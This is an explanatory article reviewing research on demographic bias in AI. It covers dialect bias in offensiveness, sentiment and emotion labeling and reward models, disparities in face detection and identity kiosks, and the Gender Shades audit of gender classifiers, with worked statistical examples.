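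In the larger set of posts, conservative and traditionalist annotators did rate African American English as more offensive. But many of those posts may have contained swearwords, while the set of 15 posts had separated swearing from dialect. Traditionalists also rated swearing in general as more offensive, so they may have been reacting partly to the swearing.

Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, so hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to change the labels. Annotators' knowledge of the dialect may matter more than their race, but the study did not measure that knowledge.

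### Sentiment and emotion in language models

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, recruited annotators who knew African American English. They had 12 people label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. For that half, they treated only the labels from three Black speakers of the dialect as correct.

By this standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the tweets with many dialect features and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often in the dialect tweets as in the others. It also missed joy four times as often in the dialect tweets.

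The better models mostly agreed more with annotators who did not speak the dialect than with those who did, particularly on joy, anger and disgust. Profanity also influenced the models and the non-speakers more than it influenced the speakers. We would expect this pattern if non-speakers had labeled the models' training data, but the evidence is indirect because Dorn and colleagues did not retrain a model on different labels.

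The speakers reported every emotion, including anger, more often than the outsiders did, except for disgust in the dialect tweets. The exact error rates are uncertain because different panels set the standard for the two kinds of tweet, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets had only one annotator.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) avoids the need for correct labels by comparing two versions of the same text. A language model translated 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English and then back into the dialect. Six open language models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, labeled each version positive, negative or neutral. To exclude tweets whose meaning changed in translation, the analysis kept only those whose original and back-translated versions got the same label from the model. Native speakers also had to judge the back-translation natural.

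Of the remaining tweets, between 13% and 48% got a different label in standard English, depending on the model. The upper end of this range overstates the effect of dialect, because some models often gave different labels even to the two dialect versions of a tweet. The published rates imply that Llama-3.1-70B, which had the highest figure, gave those two versions the same label only about 53% of the time, little more than its 47% agreement between the original and standard English. For Gemma-3, which had the lowest figure, the corresponding rates were about 97% and 85%, so changing the dialect clearly made a difference. Four of the six models were fairly consistent across the two dialect versions, and their labels changed in standard English for 13% to 21% of the remaining tweets.

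These figures don't show which dialect got the more favorable labels. The paper reports the direction of the difference only for a separate Twitter sentiment classifier, which rated 3,392 of the original tweets and 4,440 of the standard English versions as positive. Negative ratings fell from 8,473 to 8,188. This suggests a bias against the dialect, although the translation may also have made some tweets friendlier.

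### Other effects of dialect

Other recent studies found effects on outputs that are not sentiment ratings:

- **Scores for answers.** A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and developers use its scores to train language models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on White mainstream English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. Biased human judgements may therefore affect how a language model learns to respond.
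- **Judgements of people.** In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), all ten models tested associated African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a potential roommate, and nine did so for a neighbour. The paper attributes this to web text, so it may have nothing to do with annotators. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models tended to give tweets in the dialect lower scores for positive traits.
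- **Advice.** Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real conversations before factual questions. Two models changed some of their answers with the user's ethnicity or gender, and recommended lower salaries for non-White users. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so dialect alone may not be the cause.

These results don't establish that sentiment ratings are biased. A model could give an author low scores for intelligence and still correctly classify the author's praise of a film as positive.

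### Expression labels on faces

Labels for facial expressions can carry bias too, because annotators have to interpret strangers' faces. Dorn and colleagues cite psychological research in which White observers often read ambiguous expressions on Black faces as anger. If annotators do the same, a model trained on their labels will learn to classify those expressions as anger.

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue found a matching pattern in two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, by running photographs of professional basketball players through them. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than White players, even after Rhue adjusted for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

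The adjustment makes it less likely that the difference arose because the White players smiled more. But nobody knew what the players felt, and the companies' training data was not public, so the study can't show whether biased labels caused the difference. It also describes the services as they were in 2018.

*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data in AffectNet, a large collection of faces from internet searches. A separate model estimated the gender and race of the person in each of 282,853 training images. By its estimates, about 68% of the faces were White, and women and men were almost equally common overall. But 72% of the faces labeled "angry" were male, and 60% of those labeled "happy" were female.

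By the same estimates, 8.8% of both Black and White faces in AffectNet were labeled "angry". The equal percentages don't rule out label error, because different standards for Black and White faces could have offset differences in expression. The gender gap is also ambiguous, since the men in these photographs may have looked angry more often, or annotators may have read similar expressions differently in men and women.

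Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured how strongly group and expression are linked with Cramér's *V*:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(|A|-1,\;|C|-1)}}.$$

χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if group and expression were unrelated, *n* is the number of images, and |*A*| and |*C*| are the numbers of groups and expressions. The result is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the link is as strong as possible. For gender in AffectNet, it is about 0.19.

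To find out what such a skew does to a model, they built balanced sets of images and then skewed them by controlled amounts, keeping the number of images of each expression constant. Some sets had too many or too few members of one group in every expression. Others had the imbalance only among happy faces, or had opposite imbalances among angry and sad faces. They trained 198 models on these sets and measured the disparities in several ways. One measure averages the largest gap in recall between groups over all expressions:

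$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y\in C}\;\max_{a,b\in A}\left|\text{Recall}_{y,a}-\text{Recall}_{y,b}\right|.$$

Another measure, which compares how often the model predicts each expression for each group, had the strongest rank correlation with Cramér's *V*, at 0.70. The correlations for all seven measures exceeded 0.53. Each group's overall share of the data had almost no correlation with the disparities across the full set of experiments. When only that share varied, it had a clear effect, but a weaker one than a link between group and expression. Such a link usually had the strongest effect when it involved both angry and sad faces.

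The experiment shows how a skewed sample affects a model, as in the earlier examples of blond hair and gender. It can't measure label error, because it uses AffectNet's labels as the correct answers in both training and testing. Removing images until each expression has equal numbers of women and men would correct the skew, but any misread faces that remained would keep their wrong labels.

### Whether a true label exists

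The equation for label error assumes that each text or face has a true label. Researchers disagree about whether this assumption makes sense when groups of annotators give different answers.

One view is that annotators who don't know a dialect mislabel text written in it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* takes this view, assuming that "abusive" labels on African American English are incorrect because annotators do not give them once they know the dialect and race. This overstates the experimental result, since annotators who knew both still said in about 30% of answers that a tweet could offend someone. Dorn and colleagues offer better evidence for the view. They measured agreement on anger, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.71 among speakers of the dialect and 0.50 among the other annotators. The speakers seem to have recognised something that the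 others often missed.

The opposing view is that offensiveness depends on the reader, so a text can offend one group and not another without either being wrong. *Annotators with Attitudes* argues that a majority vote is therefore inadequate, and suggests that models predict how ratings vary between people or groups. Speakers of the same dialect don't always agree either, and Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" because a few people can't represent a whole community.

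On this view, the label depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 60% of outsiders and 10% of a dialect's speakers find a phrase offensive. If outsiders make up 90% of the annotators, the expected share of "offensive" votes is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%, and the majority label is "offensive". If outsiders make up half, the share is 35% and the label is "harmless". The choice of annotators therefore affects whose posts the model will flag, even when no annotator has made a mistake.

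Which view fits better depends on what the label is supposed to record. A sentiment label usually records the author's opinion, so annotators who mistake praise for a film for anger because of the writer's dialect have labelled it wrongly. An offensiveness label records a reaction, so a developer has to decide whose reactions matter. Sap and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2019 by stating as an assumption that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

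An emotion label for a face can record what the person feels, which has a true answer, or only how the expression looks, which viewers can disagree about. A high anger score for a basketball player may therefore accurately predict what a particular group of annotators would say and still be wrong about what the player feels.

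## Why face detectors miss some groups more often

Face detectors miss some groups more often than others, partly because of the photographs and partly because of how the detectors process them. Biased annotators are a less likely cause, because drawing a box around a face takes much less interpretation than labelling its expression.

### From the camera to a detected face

A camera sets its exposure for the scene. Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so at the same exposure it produces lower pixel values. Lighting also affects how skin tone appears in a photograph. Moussi and colleagues point to two photographs of Barack Obama in WIDER-FAIR in which his skin tone looks different because of the light.

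Low pixel values can make a face harder to find because random noise from the camera sensor obscures more of the contrast between its features. In an invented example, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and shadow makes the eye sockets 40% darker than the cheeks. If a light-skinned person's cheeks have a value of 180, the sockets have 108, a difference of 72. If a dark-skinned person's cheeks have a value of 50, the sockets have 30, a difference of 20. If the noise is typically 5 levels, the difference is about 14 times the noise for the first face and 4 times for the second. With half as much light, these figures fall to about 7 and 2.

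Age has little direct effect on exposure, but older people more often wear glasses, which can hide the eyes or reflect light.

The detector then looks for candidate boxes, which are regions that may contain a face. An older type of detector, the Haar cascade, compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as one over the eyes and one over the cheeks below. It applies a series of these tests to each region and discards the region as soon as it fails one, so weak contrast can rule out a face early.

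Newer detectors are neural networks. As Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, the network returns a position, a width, a height and a confidence *p* for each candidate box. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{reg}},$$

where *L*<sub>cls</sub> penalises wrong confidence and *L*<sub>reg</sub> penalises a misplaced box. This is average-error training, so groups with few faces in the data have little influence on the result. In the data Yang and colleagues used, these groups included older people and people with darker skin.

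**Overlap.** A test compares the predicted box $\hat{b}$ with the annotated box *b* by their overlap, known as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(\hat{b},b)=\frac{\text{area}(\hat{b}\cap b)}{\text{area}(\hat{b}\cup b)}.$$

If the annotated box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a 125 by 125 box around it, the overlap is 10,000/15,625 = 0.64. The face counts as found if the test requires an overlap of 0.6, and as missed if it requires 0.7. Dim light can shift the detector's box by making the edge of a face hard to distinguish from dark hair or a dark background.

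A misplaced box gives the later steps a poor crop of the face, and outside a test there is no annotated box to check it against. Yang and colleagues ran classifiers for 35 facial attributes on CelebA and found them less accurate with a detector's boxes than with exact ones. The misplacement also increased the disparity between women and men.

**Threshold.** Finally, the system reports only boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so a modest loss of confidence can multiply the misses. In another invented example, the log-odds of the confidence follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of *p* = 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and the system misses 0.13% of faces. If poor contrast lowers the mean to 2, it misses 2.3%, about 17 times as many. With a stricter threshold of *p* = 0.73, the figures are 2.3% and 15.9%.

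Other setup choices also affect how many faces a system misses. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one detector found no face in 14.9% of the test images, and adding a second detector reduced this to 3.4%. Another system, which required a minimum distance between the eyes, failed on 22% of the images at the default minimum and 3.3% at a lower one. Most of the lost images showed small faces from security cameras, so an evaluation at the default setting would have left out many of the hardest cases.

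### How much scarce training data explains

To count missed faces, researchers need a dataset whose faces were not selected by a detector. Yang and colleagues point out that most face datasets were built by running a detector first, so any face it missed never entered the data. They instead used WIDER FACE, which has 32,203 images with 393,703 annotated faces.

WIDER-FAIR adds labels for perceived ethnicity and sex to about half of those images. White people make up about 71% of it, and Asian, Black and Indian people roughly a tenth each. Moussi and colleagues used it to train YOLOv5, a popular neural-network detector, leaving out one ethnic group at a time. They kept the number of training images constant, trained each version three times, and tested all versions on the same images, which they had chosen to be similarly difficult for every group. The table shows recall, averaged over required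 overlaps from 0.5 to 0.65:

| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 |

Recall for Black faces was the lowest in every version. Training examples made some difference, since leaving Black faces out of the training data lowered their recall by 2 to 3 percentage points. The gap between Black and White faces was 6.5 points without Black faces in the training data, compared with 3.8 without Asian faces and 2.9 without Indian faces.

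But scarcity alone can't explain the gap. The detector found a larger share of Asian and Indian faces than of White ones, even though White faces were about seven times as common as either. It did so even when it had seen no labelled Asian faces, or no labelled Indian faces, in training. It apparently learned to detect these groups from other groups' faces, but this worked less well for Black faces, and the experiment does not show why.

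One person assigned all the labels from appearance alone, and the results cover only one detector. Differences of a point or less between versions could be due to chance, since each figure averages only three runs. Moussi and colleagues report no version trained without White faces, so the effect of excluding the largest group is unknown. The faces may still differ in how well they were lit, even though the test images were matched for difficulty.

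In earlier tests, Yang and colleagues hired annotators to label the perceived gender, age and skin tone of about 37,000 faces in WIDER FACE, then tested two versions of RetinaFace, a widely used detector. Recall was lower for darker skin tones, which were also rarer in the training data. But among the age groups, people aged 18 and under had the highest recall, even though the group was small. Yang and colleagues believe this is because young people often appeared in clear portraits at the centre of the image. If so, the way a group is photographed can affect recall more than the number of photographs does.

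They also tried five ways to reduce the disparities, which they measured by the standard deviation of recall between groups. The simplest gives each face *i* the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\min_{g,a,s}P(g,a,s)}{P(g_i,a_i,s_i)},$$

where *P* is the share of the training data with a given combination of gender *g*, age group *a* and skin tone *s*. If one combination is ten times as common as the rarest, each of its faces gets a weight of 0.1.

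In the smaller version of RetinaFace, the weights reduced the spread between skin tones from 1.31 to 0.98 percentage points but increased the spread between age groups from 1.54 to 1.69. In the larger version, the spread between skin tones started at only 0.96 points, and the best method reduced it to 0.81. No method removed the disparities, and some other attempts to fix models by rebalancing their data have had the same result.

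The size of the gap varies greatly between tests. In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) tested existing detectors on a new set of photographs. With a required overlap of 0.6, they reported disparities between skin tones of 8.44% for MTCNN, 6.99% for RetinaFace and 5.85% for BlazeFace. Further training on data balanced by age reduced one age disparity from 6.13% to 3.16% at an overlap of 0.7.

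Some of the variation comes from box placement. Detectors differ in how tightly they draw boxes, and Mittal and colleagues note that this distorts overlap scores. By the formula above, a tight box scores poorly against a loose annotation even if the detector has found the face. A difference in recall at a strict overlap threshold may therefore reflect badly fitting boxes as well as missed faces.

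Darker faces are still scarce in face datasets. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to estimate skin tones in widely used datasets on the ten-step Monk scale. None had a significant share of the five darkest tones, not even those built for fairness tests. A detector may therefore perform worse on very dark skin than tests on these datasets show.

### Noise, dim light and age

Real photographs are often noisy or blurred. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues tested how such flaws affect detectors. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and simulated snow, at five strengths to each of 66,662 photographs from four datasets. They ran more than five million images through commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and through three academic detectors.

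The datasets had no annotated face boxes, so Dooley and colleagues compared each detector's boxes on a damaged image with its boxes on the original. This measures how much the damage changes the detector's output, but not how many faces it misses in ordinary photographs, because a face missed in both versions counts as no change.

Every detector gave less stable results for the oldest group than for middle-aged people on every dataset. Only one dataset, which Facebook had made from videos of paid or volunteer actors, included labels for skin type and lighting. On that dataset, all six detectors were significantly less stable for people with darker skin, and five were less stable in dim light. The commercial detectors were no less biased overall than the academic ones.

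An earlier version of the study gives error rates that are easier to interpret. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested the three commercial services and counted an error whenever the number of faces found changed after the damage. The error rates on Facebook's dataset were:

| Comparison | Lower error rate | Higher error rate |
|---|---|---|
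| Skin type | Lighter: 8.5% | Darker: 9.7% |
| Lighting | Bright: 7.8% | Dim: 12.5% |
| Gender | Women: 8.9% | Men: 9.6% |

Lighting thus made a larger difference than skin type. The skin-type gap was widest among men aged 19 to 45, with 27 errors on darker faces for every 20 on lighter ones. The clearest figures on age come from other datasets. The odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest in one dataset, and 38% higher in another.

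These error rates are for the services as they were in May 2021, but more recent tests have found similar patterns. *FHIBE*, a post about a benchmark of photographs published in 2025, reports that models for several tasks, including face detection, tended to perform better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though results varied by model and task.

### Men or women

Studies disagree on which gender detectors miss more often. Dooley and colleagues found less stable results for men in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and for women in four. Mittal and colleagues also found that detectors located women more often than men. In WIDER-FAIR, a detector trained on both sexes had a recall of 0.760 for women and 0.730 for men. Training without men gave 0.788 for women and 0.711 for men, and training without women gave 0.745 and 0.731.

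According to Moussi and colleagues, *Bias and Fairness in Face Detection* (Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result. Its skin tone results match those of the other studies, since four of its five detectors were most likely to miss people with dark skin.

Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair may make women's heads appear larger in the image, but they had no data to test this. The gender labels mostly record how people look to annotators, and men and women may also appear at different distances or in different settings. Which gender the detector misses more often can therefore change with the photographs. Even if a detector finds women more often, they may not get better results later, because gender classifiers have tended to make more errors on women, particularly those with darker skin.

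### Failures at identity checks

Tests on collected photographs leave out the camera, the lighting at the site and the way people stand. To include these factors, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, had 624 volunteers use two kiosks, System A and System B. Both were already in limited use and being considered for wider deployment in travel checks.

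Cook and colleagues measured skin lightness with a colormeter on both temples instead of judging it from photographs, where lighting may alter skin tone. The scale runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The volunteers reported their own race, age, sex and height.

System A failed to obtain a usable photograph of two people, while System B failed for 44 (7.05%). System B failed more often for Black volunteers (9.40%) than for White volunteers (4.02%). The gap was wider when volunteers were grouped by measured skin lightness, with System B failing for 17.74% of the darkest group and none of the lightest.

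These factors overlap, since older people more often wear glasses, for example. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to separate them. Their best model for the probability *π* that System B fails is

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=-4.23-0.63\,L+0.52\,A+1.90\,H+1.92\,G,$$

where *L* is skin lightness and *A* is age, both in standard deviations from the average. *H* is 1 for people with a head covering and *G* is 1 for people with glasses, and both are otherwise 0. Race did not improve the model once it included skin lightness, and neither did sex or height.

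For a person of average age without glasses or a head covering, the predicted failure rate is 0.45% with the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% with the darkest. By the same formula, glasses raise these rates to about 3% and 38%. The estimates for the darkest skin are uncertain because they are based on few people. The 8.03% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the 38% assumes that glasses multiply the odds of failure by the same factor for everyone.

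The predicted failure rate rose with age, from 0.53% for the youngest volunteers to 4.40% for the oldest. People can take off glasses or a hat at a kiosk, but they can't change their age or skin.

**The same photographs, three detectors.** System B used Haar cascades from OpenCV, a free software library. To find out whether the detector caused the failures, Cook and colleagues ran three freely available detectors on 622 photographs taken by System A. They also ran them on portraits of the volunteers in front of a grey background, without glasses or head coverings. The table shows how often each detector failed to find the face:

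| Detector | Failures on portraits | Failures on System A's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

Dlib is another free library, and its standard detector looks for patterns in the direction of brightness changes. On System A's photographs, the predicted failure rate of the Haar cascade rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest, with a standard error of about 8 points. For Dlib, it rose from 0.32% to 5.91%. Height had the largest effect on Dlib, with a predicted failure rate of 22.80% for the tallest volunteers, so the position of the face relative to the camera probably matters too. Age had no clear effect on either detector, which suggests that something other than the detector may have caused the age effect in System B.

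The neural network came from files last updated in 2018, so even a fairly old replacement could have avoided these failures. Testing on the portraits alone would have shown almost no problem with any of the detectors.

In January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security published test results for its own face-recognition systems. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the CAT-2 units the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to check identity at US airports captured faces more than 99% of the time. The tests involved more than 1,600 volunteers, and the results did not vary significantly with age, gender, race or skin tone.

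A prototype for touchless checks did worse. Its detection algorithm worked 88% to 97% of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. The TSA added a step in which staff take the photograph manually, which takes two to three seconds, and planned to test other algorithms. With this step, a missed face means a short delay for the traveller, but in a system without one it could mean being refused service.

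### Spurious cue or weak contrast

A spurious correlation would cause these misses if a detector used light skin as a sign of a face. Skin tone does not determine whether something is a face, but light skin can be correlated with the label "face" when most faces in the training data are light-skinned. A detector that relied on this correlation would assign lower confidence to dark-skinned faces, even in perfect photographs.

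The evidence more strongly supports a combination of weak contrast in the photograph and a detector that handles it badly than detectors using skin colour directly, which it does not establish. The Haar cascade can't use skin colour directly because it compares brightness instead of colour. Cook and colleagues attribute the effect of skin lightness to its likely interaction with the camera's optics. Weak contrast seems necessary because the Haar cascade rarely failed on the well-controlled portraits. The detector's weakness also seems necessary because the neural network found every face in System A's photographs, so they still contained enough information to find the faces.

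The good results on portraits don't rule out a spurious cue. In the threshold example, if the mean log-odds were 6 for portraits, a cue that lowered them to 5 for dark faces would cause fewer than one miss in a million. It would have no visible effect until glasses, noise or poor light brought the confidence closer to the threshold.

Evidence from dim images is mixed for the contrast explanation. In the 2021 study, noise caused many more errors in dim images than in bright ones, as the explanation predicts. But the gap between skin types was smaller in dim light. The odds of an error were 9% higher for darker skin in bright images and 3% higher in dim ones. If weak contrast were the only cause, the gap should probably have widened. Dooley and colleagues mentioned brightness as a possible reason for the bias but did not test causes.

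Researchers can set the skin type and age of computer-generated faces. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) found that commercial detectors missed such faces more often when the skin was darker and, to a lesser extent, when the face looked older. Differences in where or how people were photographed are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap. But darker simulated skin also changes the contrast within the face, so the test can't separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of contrast.

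Yang and colleagues trained detectors so that their internal features contained as little information as possible about a person's group. If a detector relied on skin tone, this should reduce the gap. In the smaller version of RetinaFace, one method of hiding the information reduced the spread between skin tones from 1.31 to 1.01 percentage points, while another left it almost unchanged at 1.32.

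A more direct test would be to photograph the same people at several exposures, so that some images of dark and light faces had equal contrast relative to the noise. If a detector still gave the dark faces lower confidence in those images, weak contrast could not be the reason. The detector would then be relying on skin tone itself or have had too little training on other features of those faces. Retraining it with and without more dark faces could help to tell which.

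## Why gender classification from faces fails unequally

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that classified faces by gender, and all three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on any other group. The audit covered only gender classification, though people often cite it as a test of face detection or face matching.

### The Gender Shades audit

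Existing benchmarks contained too few darker-skinned women to reveal the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru labeled the skin types in two of them and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Only 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22, were darker-skinned women.

They therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The members from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa were mostly darker-skinned, and those from Iceland, Finland and Sweden were mostly lighter-skinned. All six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament. The portraits are easy to classify because the subjects posed under fairly constant light.

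A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which reduces the effect of labels that are off by one step. They chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can look very different. The gender labels came from names, titles such as "Ms", and the photographs.

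In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China. The table shows the error rates:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

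Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" labels that were wrong. However, the published figures are consistent only if they measure the share of each group that received the wrong label, which is how most readers understand them. The benchmark includes about 270 darker-skinned women, so the error rates for this group have a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points.

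Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people. The whole gap came from women, because the service did equally well on darker- and lighter-skinned men. This pattern is visible only when the results are split by both skin type and gender. Across the three services, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark and between 61% and 72% of the errors.

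Differences between the photographs could have produced such a gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru separately examined the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of them and IBM 33.1%, and neither had an error rate above 5.7% for any other group.

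Differences between the countries' photographs therefore can't explain most of the gap. The comparison with lighter-skinned women is less certain than it looks, because the South African portraits included only about 27 of them. A service with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 27 correctly about 6% of the time.

These figures describe the services as they were in 2017, and a follow-up audit later retested the same companies.

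### Skin tone, hair and face shape

The most common explanation was that the training data contained too few darker-skinned women. The audit could not test this because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru also warned that skin tone might not be the direct cause, since darker skin might correlate with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman or man, that were rare in the training data.

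**Skin tone.** In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research tested the effect of skin tone by recolouring photographs. They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and used the August 2018 version of IBM's service. The service misclassified 17.5% of the dark-skinned women and at most 1.5% of any other group.

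Skin tones in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, not hue, so the team could change a person's skin tone by altering only the brightness. One method added a constant to the brightness. The other adjusted the distribution of brightness values to match a target skin tone, which gave more realistic results.

IBM's service scored each face from 0 to 1 and labeled it male if the score was above 0.5. Lightening the skin in photos of 212 dark-skinned women changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 87% of them with the first method and 77% with the second. The first method corrected the label for only 5 women and the second for only 9. Darkening the skin in photos of 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

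Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. This understates the result of the more realistic method, which corrected about a quarter of the service's errors on dark-skinned women (9 of about 35, in a sample of 212). The test may also miss part of the effect of dark skin, because brightening a photograph can't restore detail lost through poor exposure.

Judging by the same scores, a badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the main cause of the IBM service's errors on dark-skinned women. Nearly all these women had scores close to 0 or 1, so a moderate change of threshold would have altered few of their labels.

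**Hair.** Most of the dark-skinned women whom the service misclassified had short hair. The team sorted all the women by hair length and compared the accuracy:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72%) than among the light-skinned women (46%). These figures imply an average accuracy of about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women. If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, their average would have been about 84%. Hair length would therefore explain about 4 points of the 15-point gap, and the rest would remain between dark-skinned and light-skinned women with similar hair.

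Muthukumar and colleagues then trained new classifiers on portraits cropped to exclude all hair. One classified 66% of dark-skinned women correctly, compared with 81% of light-skinned women. Another, built on a more modern network, classified between 75% and 82% of dark-skinned women and between 95% and 98% of light-skinned women correctly, depending on a setting. These results show that the gap can arise without hair. The team goes further and infers that hair is unimportant, but a classifier trained on portraits that include hair may still use it, as the results for short-haired women suggest.

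**Face shape and make-up.** To find out what else a classifier might use, the team trained a simple network on CelebA and searched for the smallest part of each portrait that was enough for the network to give the same classification. For women, this part usually included the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips appeared pink or red. For men, it was the nose and forehead.

Celebrities wear more make-up in photographs than most people do, so a network trained on them could easily learn to treat make-up as a sign of being female. Lip and cheekbone shape also differs on average between women of European and African descent, so a network that has seen mostly European faces may misread African ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not change anyone's make-up or face shape, and the network they studied was not one of the commercial services.

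### Synthetic faces that vary one trait at a time

Changing the hair in a real portrait without altering anything else is difficult. Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose synthetic faces showed that classifiers relied on hair more than people did, avoided this problem by generating every face. They worked in four steps:

1. An image generator turned lists of random numbers into 5,000 faces, and paid annotators rated traits such as skin tone, hair length and perceived gender.
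2. From these ratings, the team calculated how to change the numbers so that one trait would vary. Shortening the hair at first also made faces look more masculine, so they adjusted the directions of change to separate the traits.
3. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and female or male appearance.
4. Annotators rated the new faces, and these ratings served as the correct answers, in case the generator had not produced the intended change.

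After removing children and any faces that looked fake or ambiguous, the researchers had 5,335 images. They tested two classifiers with the same design, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset built to be balanced by race. Both did significantly worse on dark-skinned women in the researchers' reconstruction of the parliamentarians benchmark, as the commercial services had.

On the synthetic faces, skin tone made no consistent difference. To separate the effects of the traits, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted the model

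$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})}=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if a face has trait *j* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β*<sub>j</sub> is the change in the log-odds of an error when the trait is present and the others stay the same. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

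Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the different result on real portraits to a correlation between skin tone and hair length among the parliamentarians. They report that almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues report that 46% did. The two teams evidently defined short hair differently, so it is uncertain how much of the gap hair length explains.

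Synthetic faces have hidden correlations of their own. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not cause more errors on men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female, which may have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women and so hidden a real disadvantage. The generator was also trained on mostly white faces, so a face with darkened skin may have kept features more typical of white people.

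### Which explanations the evidence favours

Skin colour alone is unlikely to be the main cause, since two quite different experiments found that changing it had little effect. But both experiments left the shape of the face largely unchanged, so they can't rule out a disadvantage for women whose features, as well as skin colour, were rare in the training data.

The evidence on hair conflicts. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hair had a clear effect for women, while Muthukumar and colleagues found a large gap even without visible hair. Both results can be true if hair is one of several cues and a classifier relies on the others when hair isn't visible.

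The evidence on scarce training data is also mixed. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) report that a model trained on their FairFace dataset was more accurate on new photographs and more consistent across race and gender. But the classifier that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained on FairFace still made the most errors on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits. A more even mix of races evidently does not remove the problem, perhaps because women with short hair or no make-up remain rare within each group.

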